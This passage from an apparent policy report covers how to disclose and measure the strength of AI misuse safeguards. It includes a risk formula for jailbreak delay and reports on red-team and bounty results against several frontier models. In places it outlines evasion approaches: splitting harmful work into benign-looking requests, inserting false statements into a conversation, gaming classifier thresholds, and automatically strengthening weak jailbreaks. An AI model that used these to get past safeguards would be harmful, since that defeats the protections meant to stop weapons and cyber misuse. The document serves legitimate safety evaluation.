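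The omissions are harder to judge. Detailed threat models might well give an attacker ideas, so withholding them is reasonable. The missing account of partners' systems matters to customers who use the model through a partner, because that partner may have different safeguards. Anthropic's reason for omitting it may be good, but customers can't confirm that. An auditor with the full version could say whether the missing parts change the conclusion, without revealing what they contain.

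### Which figures would help an attacker

Some kinds of exact results are more dangerous to disclose than others, so the table covers seven kinds separately. "Evidence" marks a point that a named source supports, and "reasoning" marks an inference from how safeguards work.

| Result | What the public learns | What an attacker learns | Does delay or aggregation remove the danger? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
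| Overall block rate | How often the safeguards stop a stated set of requests | The rough odds for a single try | Aggregation removes nearly all of it | Evidence: Anthropic published several such rates. Reasoning: the attacker's small gain |
| Miss rate by topic | Whether the most dangerous topics have good protection | Which topics to try first | Broad groups remove most of it but can hide a bad result; delay helps if the developer fixes the weak topics | Evidence: Anthropic found that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others. Reasoning: the rest |
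| Hours needed to find a jailbreak | How much effort the safeguards demand of a skilled attacker | Whether an attempt is worth the time | An average reveals no method, so delay adds little | Evidence: Anthropic published the minimum and the mean. Reasoning: the attacker's gain |
| Classifier thresholds | Very little without the miss and false positive rates | How far to disguise a request, if the attacker can estimate its score | Delay until the developer changes the classifier removes most of it | Reasoning |
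| Unpatched weaknesses | That a fault exists and how long it has stayed open | Where to attack today | Delay until repair removes most of it; a count without details is safe sooner | Evidence: Anthropic fixed one monitoring bug within a day of METR finding it, as Charnock and colleagues report. Reasoning: the rest |
| Working techniques | Proof that the safeguards failed | A ready-made attack | Only partly: delay protects the repaired product, but the technique may work on others | Evidence: Anthropic on retraining, Bowen and colleagues on attacks that carry over between models |
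| Repair time | How long a known weakness stays useful | How quickly to use a new jailbreak | A range is enough | Evidence: Anthropic published a range. Reasoning: the attacker's gain |

Anthropic's decision to publish a figure shows only that one developer thought the risk acceptable. The entries on what attackers learn are based mostly on reasoning, but a developer could test them. It could give its detailed results to one red team, withhold them from an equally skilled team, and see which team broke the safeguards sooner.

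There is better evidence on whether delaying publication helps. Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date, had language models write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. Once such a repair is in place, publishing the old technique helps attackers much less against that product, but other developers' products are still exposed. Bowen and colleagues note that attacks researchers develop on open-weight models may also work on closed ones. A developer that wants to publish a technique should therefore tell its rivals first, as Kolt and colleagues recommend, and give them time to repair their systems.

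The case for publishing thresholds is weak. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.7. An attacker who knew this and had built a similar classifier could use it to revise a request until it scored 0.6. The public learns nothing from the 0.7 figure because the scale is arbitrary, and would learn much more from the miss rate and false positive rate at that threshold.

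Miss rates by topic are the hardest case because the figure a biosecurity official most needs is also the one an attacker would most want. An overall average can hide a high miss rate on one topic. If a test contains 95 requests on a topic where the safeguards miss 1% and five on a topic where they miss 40%, the overall miss rate is about 3%, which looks fine even if the five requests concern the most dangerous topic. There is a strong argument for giving the exact figures for each topic to a government body or an auditor, who could tell the public whether any topic falls below an agreed standard without naming it.

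### Secrecy, government interests and bare numbers

Critics say confidential reporting protects companies with weak safeguards, which have the most to gain from calling their results too dangerous to publish. Based on the table, companies have little excuse for withholding block rates, red-team hours and repair times. For more sensitive results, the public has to rely on someone who has seen them, so the terms of access matter a great deal. Charnock and colleagues discuss exit clauses, which let a developer stop evaluators from publishing their findings. These clauses may persuade more companies to take part, but when a company uses one, the public learns only that a review took place, and the companies with the worst results have the most reason to use them.

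Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. A company that had to publish how long its red team took to find a jailbreak could hire a weaker team, which would take longer and so make the safeguards look stronger. It would have less room to do this if an agency or auditor chose the testers and the method.

Confidential reporting to governments raises a different worry, because governments have interests of their own. A government may use the same models in its armed forces or want its own country's developers to succeed. An intelligence agency might prefer that a developer leave a weakness unrepaired so that the agency can use it. The US government has also ordered one model, Fable 5, offline, so a developer may hesitate to hand over a bad result. Kolt and colleagues deal with some of this by requiring impartial recipients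 and by letting developers report the most dangerous findings to only some agencies. That does little for people abroad, who can't vote in that country or read the agency's files. Still, government specialists may recognise dangers, especially from weapons, that neither the company nor a private auditor would. That is a good reason to give governments the results, but not to exclude other outsiders.

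Some people who would keep exact figures confidential argue that a number without context misleads the public. Three of the 2025 figures could be misread this way. Someone who read only that Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of WMDP might conclude that a third of dangerous questions got through. But WMDP leaves out the most hazardous questions on purpose, and Anthropic did not expect its classifiers to block everything that remained. The 99.7% figure could be too reassuring, because all 10,000 prompts came from the same 25 questions. The average of 50 hours is based on just four people.

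Developers can meet this objection by publishing more about the test. Readers need to know which product was attacked and when, which safeguards were on, how many requests the testers used and how they chose them, how skilled the testers were, how long they had, and what counted as success. None of this gives an attacker a working technique. Anthropic gave most of these details with its figure of 50 hours. It also warned that the contest had used earlier classifiers and that the smaller ones in its product might be easier to beat. Publishing the test questions carries more risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that in fields such as biosecurity, questions and answer keys may contain dangerous information, and that developers who see an auditor's private questions could train their models to pass.

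## How repeated attack tests become an estimate of risk

Suppose a skilled red team needs 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Whether that is long enough depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how long they would keep trying, and how much the model would help them once they got past its safeguards. In February 2025 AISI published a general procedure for evaluating safeguards. Three months later Clymer and colleagues published their example safety case, which turns the results of attack tests into an estimate of expected harm.

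### AISI's five principles

Under the AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. For example, a usage policy might forbid users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model, and the developer would turn that rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from doing so. AISI also wants the requirement to name the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions about them, since a safeguard that stops a lone amateur may do little against a criminal group.

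The developer then writes a plan that describes each safeguard. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep attackers from reaching the model. Maintenance safeguards, such as paying people to report jailbreaks, keep the other safeguards effective over time. The procedure does not cover protection against theft of the model's weights.

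Once the developer has a plan, it collects evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement. It can have a red team attack single safeguards or the whole system, run fixed sets of harmful prompts, or use AI to search for attacks automatically. AISI wants third parties to gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer gathered. The developer also plans regular reassessments. Finally, it judges whether the evidence and the plan together show that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI sees value in showing this reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions where necessary.

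The AI Security Institute (AISI) meant the procedure to work for any kind of misuse, so it contains no pass mark. AISI later said that a measure of how well safeguards work was missing, as was a threshold on that measure for a given level of risk. The safety case is one attempt to provide both.

### How long it takes to get past the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model, without safeguards, could seriously help people cause one kind of large-scale harm. They consider novice attackers with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. The developer must separately persuade experts that this is the only way the model could push risk above the limit.

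Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that such a novice would make. The set should cover each stage of the project in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. Otherwise, safeguards could look strong only because most of the test came from a stage they protect well. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to testers, the developer can substitute milder ones, but it must show that the substitution is fair, for example by training its safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

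The red team consists of hired contractors and members of the public who take part in a bug bounty. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their attacks reveal, and the developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Contractors should hold no shares in the company, since shareholders gain when the model goes on sale. Bounties must also pay well. Anthropic worked out in 2025 that its top reward of $26,000 came to about $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak takes 50 hours to find. By February 2026, Anthropic was paying up to $45,000.

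Testers may reword a request, split it up, ask another AI model for help or buy a jailbreak. They may also take the requests in any order, which makes their job easier than a real attacker's, because someone building a weapon can't skip the hard questions. An automated or human grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the model's answer would be without safeguards. Partial scores matter because a jailbreak can get past a classifier but make the model's answers vaguer or less accurate.

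For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. A slow, steady climb means each request took new work. If the line stays flat for weeks and then rises sharply, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak. The developer combines the testers' curves and extends them to cover attackers who keep trying longer than the test lasted.

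The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept getting banned would spend their time opening accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score for each ban. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. For example, if a tester works for 40 hours and would have been banned three times, and a new account takes ten hours to set up, the developer records 70 hours. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods, such as using a stolen identity, that paid testers can't try.

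Quick repairs raise a similar difficulty. The imagined developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it has discovered. A tester who found a universal jailbreak in the morning could get through the whole list of requests before the next update, whereas a novice might be able to use only three answers a day. So during the test, the developer updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers find too few jailbreaks to show how well these repairs work, the developer can write variations on one jailbreak, give several testers a different variation each, and record their results.

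### From time to expected harm

Safeguards that add months to a project will make some people give up. Clymer and colleagues express the yearly risk as

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral takes each possible length of time, multiplies the chance of success by the share of people who would invest that long, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying by D gives the expected damage.

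The developer calculates R once with each of three success curves: p_none for a world in which nobody has the model, p_pre for the model without safeguards, and p_post for the model with them. (The published formula for the no-model case contains p_pre, but the accompanying definitions show that it should be p_none.) The uplift from the safeguarded model is R calculated with p_post minus R calculated with p_none, and the developer compares that difference with its limit.

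Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none. They use the results of dangerous capability tests to estimate p_pre. The red team's results enter through one further equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a person has made, Q is the number of requests the person would make per day if the model refused nothing, and E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. For a novice who would ask two questions a day, 60 questions take 60/2 = 30 days without safeguards. If getting those questions past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice reaches the same point after 90 days, with the same chance of success. In this risk model, an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets everything the unprotected AI model would have given, and safeguards reduce risk only because fewer people keep trying that long.

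### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Each year 100 people attempt the harm, and each success does 1,000 units of damage. Half stop trying after 30 days, 40% after 90 days and 10% after 300 days. With the safeguards, work that would have taken 30 days takes 90, and work that would have taken 90 days takes 300.

| | Share of people | Chance of success with no model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
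|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 30 days | 50% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| Stop at 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Stop at 300 days | 10% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.14% | 1.55% | 0.4% |
| Expected damage a year (R) | | 140 | 1,550 | 400 |
| Uplift | | | 1,410 | 260 |

The delay moves each chance of success in the "without safeguards" column down one row. Someone who had a 0.5% chance after 30 days now needs 90 days to reach it, and someone who had a 2% chance after 90 days now needs 300. With safeguards, 30 days is too short to have any chance. The average with safeguards is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.4%, which gives expected damage of 100 × 1,000 × 0.4% = 400. Subtracting the 140 that would happen anyway leaves 260.

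If the developer's limit is 500, it can release the model only with safeguards. The safeguards remove 1,150 units of expected damage, 600 of which would have come from people willing to spend 90 days. They are less effective against the most persistent tenth, who account for half of the remaining damage.

If everyone has a universal jailbreak that works perfectly, E(r) drops to almost nothing. People's chances return to those in the "without safeguards" column, and uplift rises from 260 to 1,410, nearly three times the limit. If only some attackers have it, uplift rises by 115 units for every 10% who do, so it stays below the limit of 500 until about 21% have it. The developer could therefore stay within its limit if a handful of people kept the jailbreak to themselves, but not if someone posted it on a popular forum. This is also why Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a spread of possible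 times rather than an average, which would hide the few attackers who get through on the first day.

### Testing after release and responding within a month

The safety case relies on three policies: the developer tests before release, keeps testing afterwards, and repairs the safeguards or restricts access within a month if risk is about to exceed the limit. The worked example can show whether a month is soon enough. Suppose a perfect universal jailbreak becomes public and each successful attempt counts on the day it ends. The table shows uplift as a yearly rate.

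| Days since the jailbreak appeared | Who has had it for a whole attempt | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 260 |
| 30 | People who stop at 30 days | At least 510 |
| 90 | Also people who stop at 90 days | At least 1,110 |
| 300 | Everyone | 1,410 |

People who stop at 30 days now have a 0.5% chance of success, up from zero. This alone adds 250 to uplift, taking it past the limit. The true figure is higher, because people partway through longer attempts also gain from the jailbreak.

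Clymer and colleagues simulated the same process in more detail. They gave attempts random starting dates, made the safeguards fail completely on a chosen day, and averaged the results of many runs. When the safeguards fail, the simulation calculates how long the progress of anyone in the middle of an attempt would have taken without safeguards, then continues from that point at the faster pace. With the numbers above, a person 90 days into an attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as after 30 days without safeguards. Raising that chance to 2% would take another 60 days with the jailbreak, compared with 210 if the safeguards still worked.

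With Clymer and colleagues' own illustrative inputs, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a one-month response was quick enough. In the invented example a month is too long, mainly because so many people stop at 30 days and the model can already help them by then. The safety case requires risk to stay under the limit for at least a month even if the safeguards collapse without warning, so the invented developer would fail it on launch day, despite an estimated uplift of only 260, unless it could promise a faster response. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say the right length depends on the threat and the model's abilities. They also suggest developers hold practice drills before release.

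In their simulation, they assume the jailbreak makes the model as useful to attackers as it would be with no safeguards. This is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic found in 2025 that many jailbreaks made answers less complete. They also assume the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, which may be too optimistic if the jailbreak becomes famous. Risk may also stay high for some time after the developer fixes the weakness, because people still have the answers they already got.

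A fixed deadline helps only if the developer can meet it. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days of learning of a change that could materially weaken its argument. In February 2026 it reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak for these safeguards that had become public, but that jailbreaks it had learned about privately, through its bounty and outside red teams, took longer to fix than it had hoped. Under the three policies, a slow repair need not invalidate the safety case, because the developer can restrict access in the meantime. But the company must be willing to limit a product that customers pay for because of a weakness that, as far as it knows, nobody has used to cause harm.

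### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". In the worked example, doubling either the number of attempts, from 100 to 200 a year, or the damage from each success would double the uplift to 520, which is over the limit. Nobody has reliable figures for how many novices a year would attempt a biological attack, and the damage from a single success could range from very little to enormous.

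Anthropic declined to give a number for this reason, saying in 2025 that nobody could yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophic harm from AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It set itself the qualitative test of identifying the most likely ways that AI could help individuals with such weapons and putting significant obstacles in their path. Much of its argument resembles the safety case, but Anthropic calculated no uplift to compare with a limit, so readers have to judge whether the obstacles are significant enough.

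Multiplying several uncertain estimates produces a very uncertain result. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes this criticism of figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 for a different threat, in which a well-resourced group develops a new kind of weapon. Anthropic put the chance that any one group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. The highest product of these estimates is 400 times the lowest. Mowshowitz also argues that the steps affect one another, since groups will try more often if they think they can succeed. This second objection also applies to the safety case, which holds a fixed however much the model raises p(t).

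The defence of using the model is that decisions about release involve a judgement of risk whether or not anyone writes it down. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model generally helps more than none, and that developers can guard against error by choosing cautious inputs. They also warn that overly cautious inputs will raise false alarms and burden companies for no reason. The model is more reliable for comparisons than for absolute figures. In the worked example, the safeguards remove about 82% of the uplift, and this percentage doesn't depend on a or D because both cancel out. A developer could therefore use the model to decide which of two safeguards to improve even if it had little idea how many attacks to expect. Without a better estimate of that number, it couldn't use the model to show that expected deaths stay below a limit.

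Some of the simplifications matter as much as the numbers. Clymer and colleagues list six, admit that some are false, and say that developers can adjust all of them to err on the side of caution. One is that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. But a capable model might also lead more people to try. If its release raised the number of attempts in the worked example from 100 to 150 a year, expected damage with safeguards would be 600 and uplift would be 460, even though the safeguards worked as well as before. To be cautious about this, the developer would have to estimate how many more people would try because of the model, which no red team can measure.

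Another simplification is that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Suppose the safeguards were so strong that 30 days' work took 300 days. The equation would then give the most persistent attackers a 0.5% chance of success, half of what they would have with no model, and uplift would be −90. The model would seem to reduce risk by slowing attackers down, but in practice they would soon stop using it. The developer can correct for this by using the higher of p_post and p_none at each point. Even the higher value may be too low, because an attacker could ask the model only the questions it answers readily and do the rest of the work in other ways.

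One of those other ways is to use a different company's model, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*. A developer can include rival models in p_none, but then has to keep updating that estimate as rivals release new models or strengthen their safeguards. If a rival fixes a weak model, the uplift from the developer's own model can rise even if that model hasn't changed.

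### Attacks that need only a few answers

The equation for p_post shows why the safety case is weaker for attacks that need few requests. In the example above, each request delayed the novice by one day, so 60 requests added 60 days. If the same project required only two answers from the model, the delay would be about two days, which would make almost nobody give up. Uplift would then be close to the figure without safeguards, even though the red team had found each request just as hard.

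Mowshowitz thinks that in biology, someone may be able to do most of a project but be stuck on one or two problems that a single conversation could solve. In February 2026 Anthropic still expected people who spend months on a weapon to benefit far more from continuing help, but said it had no confident view on whether short interactions could be enough.

The two sides could test this with harmless tasks of similar difficulty. One group of novices could have a single session with an unrestricted model, and another could use it throughout the project. If the first group did nearly as well as the second, developers would have to rely much more on blocking the first harmful answer and much less on finding jailbreaks within a month.

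Clymer and colleagues describe a related problem with harms that people can cause in many ways, such as cyberattacks. No manageable set of requests will cover every kind of malware, so they suggest testing a task that is especially easy or looks especially innocent. If testers can't get help with that task, they probably can't get help with the others either. This conclusion depends on the chosen task being easier to jailbreak than the ones left out, so the developer would need evidence or expert judgement that it is.

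### How red teams differ from attackers

For the estimate to be cautious, testers have to get past safeguards at least as quickly as real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues want each tester to have more skill than the average novice, at least as much money and access, and the same information about the safeguards. A developer can also give testers advantages that attackers lack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the company let government testers see its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that sustained work with the same testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did.

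But a developer may not always be able to get testers this good. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August 2026 report that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels, and he doubts that even AISI is near the limit of what attackers could do. If he is right, a developer that based E(r) on its bounty alone would overestimate how long evasion takes and underestimate the risk. The choice of requests can cause the same error. Anthropic's bounty has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, but it gives them only eight harmful biology questions. These may be enough to show that a jailbreak is universal, but they can't represent every stage of a weapons project in realistic proportions.

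Once a skilled attacker posts a jailbreak, the average novice's skill no longer matters. The red team can find a jailbreak that has been posted or buy one that is for sale, but it is much less likely to learn of one shared only among a few people who trust each other.

### Safeguards that someone forgot to switch on

Even excellent testers learn only about the safeguards they attack. The safety case therefore includes a separate claim that the developer will keep the safeguards in place while the model is in use. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with the developer's procedural commitments and the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards.

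Anthropic's experience shows that the claim needs stronger support. The company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic was labeled as internal use.

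These people were contractors working through outside vendors, so the danger was smaller than if the public had had the same access. But for eleven months, counting only the classifiers, E(r) was close to zero for all of them, and no amount of red-teaming on the public product would have revealed it. Developers can look for such gaps. By February 2026 Anthropic was regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to the versions that Amazon and Google host, to confirm that all three blocked the same content. That check covers only the routes the developer knows about and has listed. An estimate of uplift should therefore allow for some traffic that reaches the model without passing through a classifier. In the worked example, if 5% of attackers had such a route and met no other safeguards, uplift would rise from 260 to about 318.

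### Simpler measures and more detailed models

Later work has gone in two directions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) adds detail. Its nine models each cover a different cyber risk and divide an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. For each risk, it separately estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. It can therefore account for an AI model that attracts new attackers, which the simpler formula leaves out. The estimates come from human experts, who took part in a structured survey called a Delphi study, and from language models that simulated experts. Both judged what AI models' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks would mean for real attacks. The extra detail makes the assumptions easier to examine but requires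 many more judgements, most of which are as hard to check as the number of attempts in the safety case.

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI chose a simpler measure, the average cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak by trying combinations of known techniques. They accept that a full safety case requires detailed risk modelling, and aim only for a minimum standard that every frontier model should meet. They count a technique as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. This is looser than the definition in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which requires the technique to produce the same answers as unrestricted access. Timm and colleagues also leave out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so a determined attacker might succeed where their method fails.

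A cost in dollars is easy to compare between companies and doesn't require guessing how many terrorists there are. The novices in the safety case have up to $30,000, so if the cheapest universal jailbreak costs a few hundred dollars to find, a developer can tell without calculating an integral that its safeguards won't delay them for long. A high cost is harder to interpret, because one person may pay it and then give the jailbreak to everyone else.

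Developers still have no common way to choose among these approaches. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed method for judging whether safeguards are effective or for comparing them between models. It recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do. These correspond roughly to E(r) and to the quality of the answers an attacker would get. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way a company offers a model. In the safety case's terms, each of these would need its own p_post, and the developer would have to add up the uplift from all of them before comparing the total with the limit.

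## What attack tests have found, and what they can prove

Any estimate of misuse risk depends on the results of attacks on the safeguards, and the published results seem to conflict. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 1,700 hours of attacks on its newest classifiers without a universal jailbreak, while AISI's experts needed six hours to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But the first figure is the combined time of everyone who attacked the classifiers, and the second is how long the experts took to succeed. The tests also differed in their questions, testers and definitions of success.

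### 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four successive classifier designs at Anthropic. Members of a bounty programme attacked each design through an API. They had to find a single technique that would make the protected model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $35,000 for breaking either of the two latest designs. A language model graded each answer against a list of key details drawn from an unprotected model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A technique that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability".

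| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Techniques that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious traffic to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty |
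| A probe that passes suspicious traffic to a second stage combining probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1, after 30 hours | None |

The January headline comes from the last row. The one high-risk vulnerability there produced answers to six or seven of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions in a field, and this attack seems to meet that definition. It missed the stricter standard of all eight that they used for the headline, but six good answers might still help someone a great deal with a weapon.

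The counts are also too small to show that the newest design is harder to break than the one before it. At the third design's rate, the 198,000 attempts would have revealed 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would have revealed one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test before the last two designs, replacing four of the eight questions and giving testers the old ones for practice, which may have improved their attacks.

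Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty's participants had missed these jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts.

### AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI a set of malicious cyber requests. AISI's experts found a technique that produced prohibited content for every request, including in tasks where the model uses tools over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's six hours is more comparable to the 30 hours that one tester in Anthropic's study spent on the high-risk vulnerability than to the 1,700 hours that all the testers spent together. Even those two figures are hard to compare, because one test concerned cyberattacks and the other weapons. The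 time needed to find a jailbreak can differ greatly between topics, even within a single developer's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that jailbreaks took five hours to find for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's finding. The Decoder reported that a configuration problem then kept AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six hours therefore measure only how long the safeguards lasted before the updates.

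OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more, using over 700,000 GPU hours, the equivalent of running one chip for 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Extensive testing is therefore weak evidence of safety if a few skilled people can quickly find what it missed.

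AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to leave GPT-5.6 as capable as before on public hacking benchmarks. Many other jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science exam using two attacks on Anthropic's older classifiers, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other.

### What each statement about Fable 5 covers

Anthropic reported in a system card that its public bounty for Fable 5's cyber safeguards had produced no universal jailbreak. The card also includes AISI's statement that its testers developed a jailbreak within a few hours and extended it over about two more days. Both can be true because they cover different systems and tasks.

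| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two techniques that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
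| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No answers to harmful single requests |

In both bounties, participants had to make the model carry out whole tasks, such as developing ransomware. They could use other AI models as long as the tested model did the key intellectual work. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed attack would reflect the safeguards rather than the tested model's lack of ability. The two techniques that succeeded in the public bounty worked only on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses.

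AISI's jailbreak, by contrast, at first got Fable 5 to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After two more days of work, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks.

The jailbreak was therefore fairly broad, since it worked in more than one area, but shallow. CNAS proposes scoring these properties separately, as "universality" and "depth", where depth runs from a single answer to long work by an agent. In its account of the Fable 5 test, CNAS says that AISI extended the jailbreak to multi-step work within days, but omits that the jailbreak worked only some of the time. AISI also warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the jailbreak took, because AISI had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

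Anthropic's bounty result alone would make Fable 5 look safer than AISI's test suggests. AISI developed a working jailbreak within hours, though it did not gain full use of the model's hacking skills. In the partner's test, Fable 5 resisted 30 jailbreaks that were already public, but this is little evidence that it would resist new ones.

The automated attacker gives the clearest comparison between models because it attempted the same tasks on each. It completed 73% of them on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with their normal safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5.

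### Fable 5.1 and Astra

Trajectory Labs, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards, attacked Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours before its release in September 2026. It sent more than 6,500 requests and found no universal jailbreak and no way to make Fable 5.1 produce a complete working exploit on its own. In ten sessions, testers split the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these sessions still ended with a working exploit, after a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

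Anthropic doesn't treat these as failures of the safeguards, because its policy allows each of the individual requests and it expects weaker models to do about as well unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 gave the attacker nothing new. If that expectation is wrong, a policy that judges requests one at a time let through something valuable. Giving a weaker model the same tasks, testers and hours, without Fable 5.1, would test the expectation.

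The security firm Gray Swan also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1. The attacker got useful information on two of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses, and on none of 100 plainly harmful ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, without its production classifiers, on a fixed set of prompts that AI attackers wrote to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models were bound to score badly, which exaggerates Astra's lead. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of Astra's training, to check that Astra had not simply learned to resist the attackers it trained against.

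Another test uses attackers that adjust their approach after each answer. Astra succeeds only if it resists every attempt within a set limit, which is closer to what a safeguard must do against a persistent attacker. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too.

### Testing safeguards that are already in use

A test before release can miss faults in the product people use. Cunningham and colleagues learned during development that software bugs around a classifier can act as jailbreaks even if the classifier is perfect. After release, testers attack the live system, including any changes the developer has made since launch.

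Bounties can continue as long as the product is on sale. After Fable 5 came back online in July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks through the bounty platform HackerOne. Fable 5's private bounty was so hard that Anthropic began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. Hourly pay also improves measurement because it gives people who expect to fail a reason to keep trying. OpenAI planned to run its automated search continuously after GPT-5.6's release and to retest after each repair.

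Anyone can report a jailbreak, so someone has to check the claims. After Fable 5's launch, one researcher said he had broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic may well be right, but it was judging its own product. An independent grader could have settled the matter without publishing the examples.

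Government testers offer some of that independence. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI continuing access to its classifiers, and in September 2025 it reported that they had found weaknesses both before and after deployment. It did not say which examples came from deployed systems. The testers got past the classifiers entirely in one case by inserting false statements into a conversation. In another, they disguised harmful exchanges with a universal jailbreak so sophisticated that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one technique. They also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

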